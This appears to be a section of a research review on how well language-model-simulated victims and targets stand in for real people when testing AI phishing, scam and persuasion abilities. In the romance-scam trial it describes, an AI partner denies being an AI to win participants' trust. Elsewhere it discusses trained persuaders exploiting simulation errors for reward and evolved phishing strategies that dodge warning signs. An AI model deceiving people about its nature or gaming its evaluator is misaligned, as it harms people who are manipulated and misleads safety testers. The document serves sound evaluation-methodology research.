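Whether someone clicks on a phishing email depends on much more than the message. A person with forty unread emails who is expecting a parcel may click on something they would normally delete. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, note that workload, time pressure and workplace norms often shape people's susceptibility to phishing. Simulated victims usually read a single message with their full attention. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) comes a little closer to a real office by having simulated recipients carry on with routine email in a network drawn from Enron's records. But an attack still succeeds only if the recipient explicitly chooses to click or open an attachment, although people often click without really choosing to.

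Habit also affects whether people fall for phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises earlier research in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility to phishing more than rule-based training did, which suggests that people sometimes click out of inattention rather than ignorance. If some people habitually click and others rarely do, a simulation that creates a new victim for every message would miss the difference. Suppose a third of employees click on 30% of phishing emails and the rest click on 4%, for an average of about 12.7%. After ten emails, about 55% of employees have clicked at least once. If every simulated employee instead has a 12.7% chance of clicking on each email, the simulation matches the click rate for each email but predicts that 74% will click at least once.

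Real victims also don't know that anyone is testing them, whereas a simulated victim's prompt often contains a strong hint.

Finally, a scam may succeed only rarely, because a scammer who contacts a million people can make a living from a tiny fraction of them. To distinguish a scam that works on 2% of people from one that works on 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simulating that many people costs less than recruiting them. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), which describes phishing attacks evolved against simulated victims, notes that studies on people are also slow and can cover only a few kinds of attack. But simulated answers vary too little, which makes rare responses even rarer.

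### Victims built from personality traits

*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents SE-VSim, a simulation that builds its victims from the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A language model plays the victim from a prompt that describes the victim's personality in words. Another plays an attacker who poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency on a professional network like LinkedIn and tries to obtain personal information, financial details or intellectual property. Each of the nine combinations of role and type of information has 100 malicious conversations and 50 harmless ones, making 1,350 in all.

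The researchers score each malicious conversation from 1 (unsuccessful) to 3 (highly successful). The middle score includes cases where the attacker has gained the victim's trust but not yet the information. Including these cases is sensible because many real scammers spend weeks building trust before asking for anything, although SE-VSim's conversations last only ten turns. Two human judges and GPT-4o-mini mostly agreed on the scores, with a kappa of 0.80.

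That agreement shows that the judges could tell what the simulated victims had done, but not that real people would have done the same, since no real person talked to the attacker. For human evidence, Kumarage and colleagues compare their results with earlier research on personality. Agreeable victims were especially vulnerable in both, but this is weak evidence because a language model needs almost no information about scams to make an agreeable character trusting.

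More surprisingly, highly conscientious victims were also more vulnerable, particularly when the attacker posed as a funding agency. Kumarage and colleagues explain this with research showing that conscientious people tend to follow rules. But they also cite studies that link *low* conscientiousness to phishing, so they could have found support for either result. Each personality profile also appears in only 30 malicious conversations per attacker role, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

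An alternative is to fit a model to each person's own past decisions about emails, as in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024). That paper criticises an earlier victim simulation for relying on broad personality traits instead of data on how individuals behave. The same criticism applies to SE-VSim.

### An ordinary user in 18,648 scams

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the victim almost no personality; it was always an "ordinary user". Eight language models took turns as scammer and victim in 18,648 English and Chinese dialogues, covering ten kinds of fraud described by China's Ministry of Public Security. Two people checked how each dialogue ended.

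The scam succeeded in 4.1% of dialogues in one language and 5.4% in the other. The victim recognised it in 37.9% of Chinese dialogues and 32.6% of English ones, and most of the rest ended without a clear result. A success rate of around 5% may sound realistic, but it depends heavily on the set-up:

- The prompt presented the victim with a potentially suspicious situation, which real scammers try hard to avoid doing.
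- Dialogues stopped after ten turns. Those without a clear result lasted more than nine turns on average, so many scams probably ran out of time.
- The percentages imply that about 28% of Chinese dialogues and 21% of English ones broke down, mostly because of the models' safety training. Excluding these would raise the success rate to roughly 5% to 7%.

Yuan and colleagues say that their success rates are not estimates of how well scams work on people, and they leave comparison with human responses to future work. They mainly wanted to know how tactics follow one another. For example, simulated victims often responded to urgency by delaying and to claims of authority by trying to verify them. Studying these sequences is a more reasonable use of the simulation than estimating success rates, but it is still unclear how often real victims respond in these ways.

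A prompt can also partly determine the outcome. For *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) generated 3,201 scam conversations with simulated victims aged 65 to 85. They gave each victim a target outcome, which guided the conversation but did not guarantee how it would end. About 17% of the victims complied fully and 55% partially. These proportions are suitable for training a scam detector, but they cannot be used to estimate how many older people would comply.

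Even deciding whether a simulated victim has complied can be difficult. When Lochstampfor and Roy checked their automatic labels, they had to change 49.8% of them. One common mistake was to count victims as complying when they mentioned a credit card only to say they didn't have it with them. Testers can avoid this problem by making the victim pay through a fixed command, so the outcome doesn't depend on interpreting what the victim wrote.

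### Scam baiters are not victims

Basta, Atkins and Kaafar (2025), in *Bot Wars Evolved*, generated 3,200 dialogues between language models playing scammers and victims, and compared them with 338 transcripts of real scam calls, 179 hours in total. The calls came from YouTube and involved fake refunds, rewards, technical support and social security problems.

But the people in these recordings were scam baiters, who pretend to fall for a scam to waste the scammer's time. Researchers use their calls because, as *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) explains, people rarely record their phone calls and victims may be too embarrassed to share the recordings. Basta and colleagues gave their simulated victims the similar aim of keeping the scammer talking as long as possible while revealing as little as possible. That aim suits Bot Wars, which is meant to occupy scammers, but it makes the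 simulated victims unsuitable for measuring how often a scam would work.

Victims played by GPT-4 used convincing language, scoring about 2.99 out of 3 for naturalness, although GPT-4 was also the judge. Their replies were about as long as the baiters'. The next table shows how many kinds of personal information they revealed per conversation, on average.

| Victim and scammer | Refund | Reward | Social security | Support |
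|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baiter, human scammer | 0.80 | 1.09 | 2.22 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4, Mixtral | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5, DeepSeek | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek | 1.8 | 2.42 | 2.6 | 2.39 |

In social security scams, GPT-4 revealed about as much to a DeepSeek scammer as the baiters revealed to real ones, but less than half as much to a Mixtral scammer. GPT-3.5 revealed nothing. Even if a tester chose the pair of models that came closest to the baiters, the match wouldn't show that the simulated victims comply as real victims do. Baiters usually make up the details they give, such as account numbers, so their transcripts could contain the same words as those of victims who lost access to their bank accounts.

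The numbers are also less precise than you'd expect from the size of the dataset. Basta and colleagues generated 100 dialogues for each scam and pair of models, but many of the percentages they report alongside these averages, such as 83.33%, can't come from 100 dialogues and instead fit samples of between 6 and 23.

Basta and colleagues argue that the transcripts are representative because the apparent ages of the people called resemble those in Australian scam statistics. However, age was unknown in 55% to 82% of the transcripts, depending on the scam. Even a perfect match in age wouldn't make baiters behave like victims.

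### Human benchmarks for phishing

Phishing emails have better human benchmarks, because researchers can record who clicks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), participants received one of four kinds of email. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for personalised emails written entirely by AI, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. Personalised AI emails can therefore be very effective, but equal click rates in one study don't prove that they are exactly as good as an expert's.

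A larger study, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), tested emails on roughly 9,000 employees of one organisation. The emails imitated attacks from a colleague's compromised account, and those written by AI were at least as effective as those written by people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had only 112 participants, but it may be more useful to a tester who wants to know why people click, because its participants were each asked to explain why they had or hadn't.

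These results vary so widely that no single human click rate can validate a simulation. A simulated click rate of 12% would match the ordinary emails in one study but be 42 points too low for the personalised ones. Testers can also easily change a language model's click rate by changing its prompt. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts people's susceptibility in phishing simulations at about 9% to 20%, and reports that AI email assistants failed more than 97% of the time under some instructions. The assistants weren't playing people, but a persona prompt could presumably have as large an effect on a simulated victim, such as the mark in MakeMePay. A more demanding check is whether one unchanged simulation reproduces the differences in human click rates between several kinds of message.

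### A week with a false friend

There is much less human evidence on scams that develop over many conversations. In romance-baiting scams, criminals build a close relationship with someone before persuading them to put money into a fraudulent investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from such operations, many of whom were forced to work there. In one operation it examined, 87% of staff worked on making contact and building trust, and a small group of senior staff took the money. A ten-turn simulation leaves out most of this work.

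Gressel and colleagues then enrolled 32 people in a trial. Ten withdrew for reasons unrelated to the study, mainly lack of time or interest. The remaining 22 each exchanged text messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a person with six hours' training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI system that made small typing errors, waited before answering and denied being an AI. Participants thought both were human. They reported significantly more trust in the AI partner and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

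On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% of participants (roughly ten people) installed the AI's app, and 18% (roughly four) installed the human's. The researchers describe the difference as significant, but with these counts, an exact paired test gives significance at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may also have found one app more useful than the other.

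The trial is good evidence that an AI system can win people's trust over a week without being discovered. It only suggests that this trust makes people more compliant, and it doesn't estimate how many would hand over money. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that installing a harmless app involves lower stakes than investing. They told participants to keep talking, so the trial can't show how many people would have ignored the first message. A simulation of romance scams could use the trial as a rough check on trust, but not yet as a benchmark for financial loss.

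### Saying, role-playing and doing

Researchers can ask people what they would do, watch what they do in an experiment, or record what they do in ordinary life. A simulation that matches the results of one method may not match the results of the others.

Francia and colleagues measured stated intentions. They recruited 180 American workers, asked about their jobs, and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails for each person. Two emails mentioned only the workplace. Others also included the person's name and job title, some of those added their responsibilities, and the most personalized added a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

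Across 1,436 responses, each extra level of detail raised the convincingness rating by 2.4 points and the odds of choosing the link by 28%. All three extra levels together roughly double the odds, which would raise a 20% rate of choosing the link to about 34%. Participants' explanations suggest that more detail didn't always help because wrong or vague details made them suspicious, while details that fitted their work made an email more believable.

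Francia and colleagues stress that choosing the link in a survey is not the same as clicking on it. Their participants knew the emails were phishing and had to choose one of the four responses, none of which was to ignore the email. The study can therefore serve as a benchmark for simulated people who answer the same survey question, but it can't validate a predicted click rate for a real inbox.

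*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) tested a security cue meant to make people wary of a suspicious email, first with people playing a role and then with a real phishing email. Among people who opened the real email, 48.9% of those who didn't see the cue clicked, compared with 37.2% of those who did. The cue had a stronger effect in the role-play. A language model simulating a victim is also playing a role, so it could reproduce the human role-play results perfectly and still exaggerate how well the cue protects people in practice.

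Those percentages count only people who opened the email. The click rate among everyone who received it is

click rate = (share who open the email) × (share of those who then click).

If half of the recipients had opened the email without the cue, about 24% of all recipients would have clicked. Simulated victims almost always read the message, so testers should compare their click rate with that of people who opened the email. Otherwise the simulated victims could seem too gullible because some real people didn't open it.

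### A study of real and simulated victims

No published study seems to have compared real and simulated victims on the same phishing or scam messages. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of phishing written by language models, describes only one of its 56 core studies as a victim simulation. A direct comparison of real and simulated victims is feasible, at least for emails.

**Messages.** The researchers could use twelve emails, one for each combination of three tactics, two levels of personal detail, and AI or human authorship. All should be newer than the language models under test. The researchers should also send ordinary emails with safe links, because otherwise a simulated victim who never clicks any link would seem careful.

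Volunteers would first complete a questionnaire and, if they agreed, share their results from earlier phishing tests at work. The researchers would then randomly assign them to receive the emails unannounced in their normal inbox, handle them in a laboratory role-play, or say in a survey what they would do. A simulated counterpart of each volunteer, built from the same information, would face all three settings.

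This makes it possible to find out where an error comes from. Let *S* be the click rate that simulated people predict in the survey, *I* the rate that real people predict for themselves, and *F* the real rate in the inbox. Then

*S* − *F* = (*S* − *I*) + (*I* − *F*).

If *S* is 30%, *I* is 28% and *F* is 12%, the simulation overestimates real clicking by 18 points, but 16 of those points come from the difference between what people say and what they do. A language model that imitated survey answers better would barely reduce the error.

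The researchers would log who opens an email, clicks, starts to type a password or reports the message. The password page would store nothing. To include a financial loss, they could give participants a small balance that a scam might take, and restore it afterwards. They should compare the average behaviour of simulated and real people, and also check whether the simulation predicts each person's behaviour better than that person's past click rate does.

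If 12% of people click, as in the example above, about 920 people in the inbox group must open an email for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point error in the simulated click rate. Detecting a 3-point error in the difference in click rates between two kinds of email takes about 1,840 people for each kind. Sending several emails to each person would reduce the number of people needed.

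**Consent.** Volunteers would agree, several weeks in advance, to receive some deceptive messages at unspecified times. This could make them more careful than usual. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), a study of people who hadn't been warned, speculates that awareness of a study may not matter much. The researchers could check for an effect by comparing the volunteers' click rate with the rate in their employer's routine phishing tests. They should leave out of the emails the names of real colleagues, who haven't agreed to take part. Francia and colleagues used a survey partly to avoid that risk.

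The trial by Gressel and colleagues offers a model for protecting participants in studies that deceive them. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, checked the conversations twice a day and had rules for stopping. They explained everything at the end and let participants delete their data. In an email study, the full explanation would have to wait until the last message, because people who received it after their first click would be on their guard for the remaining emails.

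A paired study of long romance scams would be much harder to justify, because debriefing can correct a false belief about an email but may not undo an emotional attachment. One participant wrote "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real" after only a week with the AI partner.

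## Choosing or training persuaders against simulated people

The checks described so far compare how real and simulated people respond to messages written without using the simulation. Developers, researchers and attackers can also use simulated people to pick the most persuasive of many messages, or to train a persuader by rewarding it whenever a simulated target gives in. A simulation that has passed every earlier check can still fail in these uses, because a message can score highly by exploiting an error in the simulation instead of a real human weakness. A longer search finds more messages of both kinds.

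### The best of a hundred messages

Suppose a tester has a model write 100 messages, scores them all on simulated people and keeps the best one. Let *s* be a message's simulated score and *h* its real effect, each measured in standard deviations from the average message. Assume that *s* and *h* are jointly normal, which means that both follow normal curves and that a straight line relates them, with even scatter around it. Then

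expected *h* given *s* = ρ*s*,

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real effects. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.3, the winning message's expected real effect is only 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75. It won largely because the simulation's error happened to favour it.

The correlation falls when the real effects are closer together, as they probably would be among a hundred messages from one model on one topic. It could therefore be as low as 0.3, even though it was 0.85 across 70 survey experiments. The table shows how the winner's real effect depends on the correlation and the length of the search.

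| Messages tried | Winner's simulated score | Real effect if ρ = 0.3 | Real effect if ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

For example, suppose the messages' simulated and real effects both have a mean of 8 points on a 100-point scale and a standard deviation of 2. The message that does best of 100 in the simulation would then move simulated people by about 13 points but real people by about 9.5.

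The opposite error is more dangerous in a safety test. The tester may discard messages that would work very well on people because they score poorly in the simulation. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the model can write any message worth more than 12 points, so they shortlist the ten messages with the highest simulated scores and test those on real people. On average, about two of the 100 messages would pass 12 points with people, but slightly more than half the time the shortlist would contain none of them. The human test would then give a reassuring result even though the participants were real and the measurements accurate. Someone misusing the model could try messages directly on the public and find the ones the tester discarded.

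Joint normality is also an optimistic assumption, because it implies that a longer search always helps at least a little. Suppose that one message in a thousand contains a loophole, such as a phrase that the language model associates with stories in which the target gives in. These messages get enormous simulated scores but have only an average effect on people. A tester who checks the simulation on 200 randomly chosen messages has an 82% chance of seeing no loopholes. A search through 10,000 messages will find about ten and select one of them. Its real effect will be the average, 8 points, which is worse than the tester would probably have got from a search through 100.

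Training goes further than selection because it changes what the persuader writes. A message that the original model would write once in a million attempts will almost never appear among 100 candidates, but if it earns a high reward, training can gradually make it the persuader's normal reply.

### A reward model trained on real conversations

Selection can work when the predictions come from enough human data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which AI models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in Britain. The researchers used conversations from the first experiment to train a reward model, which scores possible replies.

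The researchers split 56,283 conversations into partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second and so on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, the participant's ratings of the conversation, and whether the participant had marked the latest message as especially compelling. These extra tasks helped prevent overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

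In the second and third experiments, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers randomly assigned new participants to persuaders with or without this selection, so the result doesn't depend on the reward model's scores.

Two open Llama models had an effect of 7.3 points without the reward model, which added 2.3 points. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9 and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model's predictions helped it pick more persuasive replies, although it contained no stated theory of why people change their minds.

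Models that commercial developers had already trained extensively gained much less. The reward model made no detectable difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third. The average gain was about 0.6 points, on top of an effect of 9.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

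They also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, meaning those after which people's opinions moved further than expected. This produced no significant gain. Some of those opinions probably moved for reasons unrelated to the AI's replies, so choosing these conversations may have been another case of selecting partly on error.

Other limits affect what a tester can conclude from the reward model's success:

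- The search was mild. The best of 12 candidates averages only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 only 1.9. All the candidates were also replies that the persuader might have written anyway, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward model would hold up against a persuader trained to maximise its score.
- The gain is probably not the maximum. The reward model chose among replies written with the same persuasion strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across strategies would work better.
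- The Llama models made about one more checkable claim per conversation with the reward model, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. A tester who looked only at opinions would have missed this cost.
- The participants were taking a paid survey about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would keep up such demanding conversations elsewhere.

The reward model had a large advantage over most simulated people because it learned from actual opinion changes in the same kind of conversation and among the same kind of participants. Its success is therefore weak evidence for selecting messages with a language model merely told to play a person.

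### Persuaders trained on language models

Cheng, Shen and their co-authors used their simulated criminal trials to train persuaders as well as targets. Three small language models learned to play the prosecution through reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the court's final belief in guilt minus its starting belief. GPT-5-mini played the court. In one version of the training, it was always told to follow Bayes' rule, and in the other, its belief-updating rule varied from trial to trial.

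Cheng and colleagues then tested the trained persuaders on 100 trials against courts with varied rules, some with more extreme settings than in training. They also tested the persuaders against courts with settings fitted to real verdicts. The table gives the average change in the court's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Persuader | Varied courts, after Bayesian training | Varied courts, after varied training | Fitted courts, after Bayesian training | Fitted courts, after varied training |
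|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.397 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

Varied training improved the results against varied courts by 2.5% to 12%. Against the fitted courts, it improved Llama's result by about 70% but made Mistral's 7% worse. Training on several kinds of target therefore seems useful, but the benefit depends heavily on which targets the persuader is later used on.

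GPT-5-mini played the court in both training and testing, so the results don't show whether the persuaders learned to convince people or only to convince GPT-5-mini. Some of the scores also look suspiciously high. After varied training, Llama raised the supposedly Bayesian court's belief in guilt by 0.491 on average, from 0.5 to near certainty.

This is odd given a theorem by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, which Cheng and colleagues cite. If a court starts with an accurate belief, follows Bayes' rule and knows how the prosecution chooses what to reveal, its final beliefs must average out to its starting belief over many cases. The prosecution can make the court certain of guilt in some cases only if the court's belief in guilt falls in others. An average of 0.99 could still be reasonable if nearly all the defendants were guilty, but then the starting belief of 0.5 was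 inaccurate. It seems more likely that GPT-5-mini made too little allowance for the prosecution's motives. A persuader rewarded for exploiting that weakness might do much worse with a suspicious juror.

After varied training, all three models did better than GPT-5-mini in the prosecution's role, but Cheng and colleagues measured the improvement only on a language model. The improvement may also hold with people, in which case anyone with a small open model and a simulated court could build a persuader stronger than a much more capable system.

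They also ran MakeMePay and MakeMeSay with targets that followed different belief-updating rules. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to pose little risk with Bayesian targets but often succeeded with other kinds, particularly those that followed Grether's rule. This is another example of false reassurance, because a developer who used only Bayesian targets would have passed the model.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small Llama model to persuade a larger one that played the target. Its persuasion also improved against targets played by Mistral and Qwen models, which the paper takes as a sign that the persuader hadn't only learned to exploit one model's architecture. This is reasonable evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on a quirk specific to Llama, but much weaker evidence that it would carry over to people, since models from different developers can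 share the same errors.

### Phishing evolved against a simulated victim

A persuader can also improve without training if a search keeps rewriting its instructions. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* evolved phishing strategies with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, combines and alters the most successful candidates. Llama 3.1 8B played both the attacker and the victim. The search ran for 30 generations of 15 strategies, and the attacker wrote three social media messages from each strategy.

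The victim rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was to visit the link in each message. When choosing which strategies to build on, the algorithm gave each one a weight of 1.4<sup>*v*</sup>, where *v* is the strategy's average rating. A strategy rated 7.0 was therefore about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 4.6. The next generation consisted of the three best strategies, nine combinations of earlier ones, and three more altered using psychological theories picked at random from a list of 250.

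The median rating rose from about 4.6 in the first generation to 7.0 in the last. Early strategies relied on urgency and exclusive offers, while later ones flattered the victim's expertise and appealed to shared values. Ratings rose more slowly when the victim had official British advice on spotting phishing, and the most successful strategies in that case avoided the warning signs the advice describes.

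These ratings can't show whether the attacks became more dangerous to people, because nobody calibrated the scale against real clicks. A rating of 7 can't be read as a 70% chance of a click. The search also rewarded whatever raised Llama's rating of messages that Llama had written. One late strategy included an instruction to emphasise "system justification bias", which the paper concedes may not be meaningful. The algorithm apparently kept some psychological jargon that had no obvious function. The paper acknowledges that the effect on real people is uncertain.

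The experiment is still useful for generating ideas. A security team could look through the evolved strategies for tactics that its training doesn't cover, then test harmless versions of the most plausible ones. A tactic that died out may still be dangerous, since one that works on busy people may fail on a language model that reasons about every message before rating it.

### What happens when the targets are people

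Few researchers have developed or compared persuaders on simulated people and then tested them on real ones. The environmental study described earlier was discouraging, since most of the strategies its researchers picked with the help of simulated people had no detectable effect on real people.

*DiPS* (2026) had more mixed results. It compared three methods an AI operator could use to persuade residents to evacuate, first with simulated residents and then with people who each played one of the same characters. The overall acceptance rate was similar in both experiments, and the DiPS method did best overall. But the simulation was wrong about several characters. In simulation, the other two methods persuaded Bob and Mary easily, but when people played these characters, they were substantially easier for DiPS to persuade. A tester who used the simulation to choose a method for each character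 would have chosen wrongly for both. The human participants were also acting and did not have to leave a real home, so their results may not carry over to real evacuations.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated target didn't respond to much of what persuaded people. Researchers compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on human targets and on a "rational bot" that chose according to fixed values. Human persuaders could work out what to tell the bot and o3 couldn't, but o3 was better at persuading people. In the experiment closest to ordinary persuasion, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and human persuaders 45%, often with messages that wouldn't have persuaded the bot.

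The researchers had to infer what the human targets in that experiment valued, so the comparison with the bot is approximate. But the reversal is worrying for safety testing, because anyone who tested o3 only on the bot would have concluded that it was a poor persuader. Training o3 against the bot would have taught it to diagnose missing information, which may be a useful skill, but would not have rewarded whatever made it persuasive to people.

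### Checks on another kind of simulation

One safeguard is to choose or train the persuader against one simulation and then test it on a second one used only for testing. If it does much worse on the second, it has probably learned to exploit the first. Success on both is stronger evidence the more the two simulations differ.

Suppose that both simulations correlate with real effects at 0.3, and with each other at 0.8 because they share many errors. If the tester again uses the first simulation to pick the best of 100 messages, the winning message will score about 2.0 standard deviations above average on the second. That looks like strong confirmation, but the message's expected effect on people is still only 0.75 standard deviations above average. Shared errors are a realistic worry because language models judging replies on ChangeMyView agreed with each other more than with the people who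 wrote the posts.

Replacing one prompted assistant with another is therefore a weak check. A better check would combine a prompted target with one steered by an equation, a simulated user built from a base model, and a reward model trained on human conversations. The targets should also resist for different reasons. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) points out that real people may resist because of an entrenched belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of being pushed, or ambivalence, and that existing tests largely ignore these differences. A persuader that has learned to wear down polite objections might fail with someone who resents being pushed.

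Testers should also vary the wording of the persona prompt. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompts, bias and behavioural drift among the problems with training on simulated users. If a small rewording removes most of the persuader's gain, the gain is unlikely to come from a general human weakness.

### Fresh people after each round

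Only a test on people, run after the optimisation, can show how much of the improvement is real. A simulation that accurately predicts responses to the original persuader's messages may be wrong about the messages a later version has learned to write. Each new round of training can also expose errors in the simulation that the previous round did not reach.

The participants have to be new as well, because human results are noisy and selecting the version with the best result also favors versions that got lucky. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally persuasive versions of a persuader on 100 people each, and individual belief changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each version's average then has a standard error of 2 points, so the version with the best result will appear about 3.7 points better than average by chance.

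In their later comparison with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing skilled persuaders. They ran a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks, invited back roughly the top tenth, and measured how well they persuaded new people, so the final measurement didn't include the luck that had helped some of them through the tournament.

The Levers study used a related method, cross-fitting, to estimate the effect of the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. It used part of the data to identify those combinations and the rest to estimate their effect. The estimate was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination.

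A fresh test needs many participants if the real gain is small. A tester would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-point gain in the earlier example. If the tester then uses the results to improve the simulation, as *DiPS* did, testing the next version requires a new sample.

### Limits on the search

Testers can also stop the search before it reaches messages that nobody has checked. The simplest way is to choose from a small number of ordinary candidates, as in the Levers study. In training, they can add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Cheng and colleagues' persuaders maximised

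average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained persuader's probabilities for different messages differ from the original's, and β sets the size of the penalty. A larger β keeps the persuader closer to messages on which the simulation's accuracy is known. Cheng and colleagues used a β of 0.01.

A sensible procedure is to save versions of the persuader at several stages of training and test each on new people. If the effect on simulated people keeps rising while the effect on real people levels off or falls, the persuader is mostly learning to exploit the simulation, and the tester should go back to an earlier version.

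These limits make a successful persuader's score easier to trust, but they also weaken any claim that the risk is below a threshold. An attacker can try more than 12 candidates, move further from the original model, and use real clicks and payments to guide the search. To rule out a serious risk, a tester therefore needs a search guided by human responses too, and should report how many messages were tried and how far training changed the persuader.

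## Correcting simulated results with a human sample

Testers can use human data to correct a simulation's results as well as to check them. They measure how far simulated people's responses differ from those of the real people they stand for, then remove that error from the result of a much larger simulation. The corrected average can be trustworthy even when the simulation is poor, but the method reduces the number of human participants needed by less than one might hope.

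### Three ways to use simulated people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies. In one, researchers check a simulation against people in one setting and then rely on it in related settings without human data. This is safe only if the model hasn't seen the test material and its errors leave the estimate unchanged. A good match in one setting can't establish either condition in another. Hullman and colleagues also cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios. In persuasion testing, this strategy can help a tester decide what to investigate next, but it can't establish the size of an effect or show that a risk is below a threshold.

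Researchers can also explore with simulated people and then confirm the promising results with real ones. An error in the simulation can't have created an effect that holds up in the human study. But the simulation may be a poor filter, since GPT-4 found many effects in Cui and colleagues' replications that people had not shown. At the rates in that study, if 10% of tactics work on people, only about 11% of those that pass the filter will work. Ranking tactics by the size of their simulated effect might do better, though small effects are hard to predict. Hullman and colleagues describe a set of simulated social situations, such as bargaining over a mug, in which the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right and failed on two of the smaller ones. Confirming only the promising results also can't show that the discarded tactics are harmless.

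Statistical correction combines the human and simulated samples in one estimate. This estimate can support a claim about the size of an effect, with a margin of error, if the human sample represents the people the claim is about. Ludwig and colleagues describe simulated participants used this way as amplifying human participants, not fully replacing them.

### The correction term by term

Suppose a tester wants to know how far a persuader moves people's beliefs on a 100-point scale. The tester tries the persuader on 200 real people, on a simulated counterpart of each, and on 10,000 more simulated people built the same way. Beliefs move by an average of 4.0 points among the real people, 9.0 among their counterparts, and 8.6 among the additional simulated people.

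Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines these averages:

corrected estimate = *H* − *w*(*C* − *S*).

*H* is the average for the real people, *C* is the average for their counterparts, and *S* is the average for the further simulated people. The weight *w* sets how much the simulation influences the result. When *w* is zero, the estimate is the human average.

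The term in brackets adjusts for luck in who took part. *C* and *S* both estimate the average response of the same simulated population, so they should differ only by chance. Here the counterparts moved 0.4 points further than the other simulated people, which suggests that the 200 participants happened to be slightly easier to persuade than the population they came from. With full weight on the simulation, the corrected estimate is 4.0 − 0.4 = 3.6. With a weight of 0.3, it is 4.0 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 3.88.

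The simulation more than doubles the real effect, but this doesn't bias the estimate because *C* and *S* contain the same exaggeration, which cancels out. The full-weight version can also be written as *S* − (*C* − *H*), the large simulated result of 8.6 minus the measured error of 5.0.

The best weight is the one that gives the smallest random error. When the simulated sample is very large, it is

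*w* = *r* × (standard deviation of human responses) / (standard deviation of simulated responses),

where *r* is the correlation between people's responses and those of their counterparts. The next table assumes that *r* is 0.3 and that both standard deviations are 20 points, so the best weight is about 0.3.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Real people only | 4.0 | ±2.8 |
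| Simulated people only | 8.6 | ±0.4 |
| Corrected, weight 0.3 | 3.88 | ±2.6 |
| Corrected, full weight | 3.6 | ±3.3 |

The simulation alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is centred on the wrong value. Giving the simulation full weight is less precise than ignoring it, because the counterparts add more noise through their individual errors than they remove. When the two standard deviations are equal, full weight improves precision only if *r* is above 0.5.

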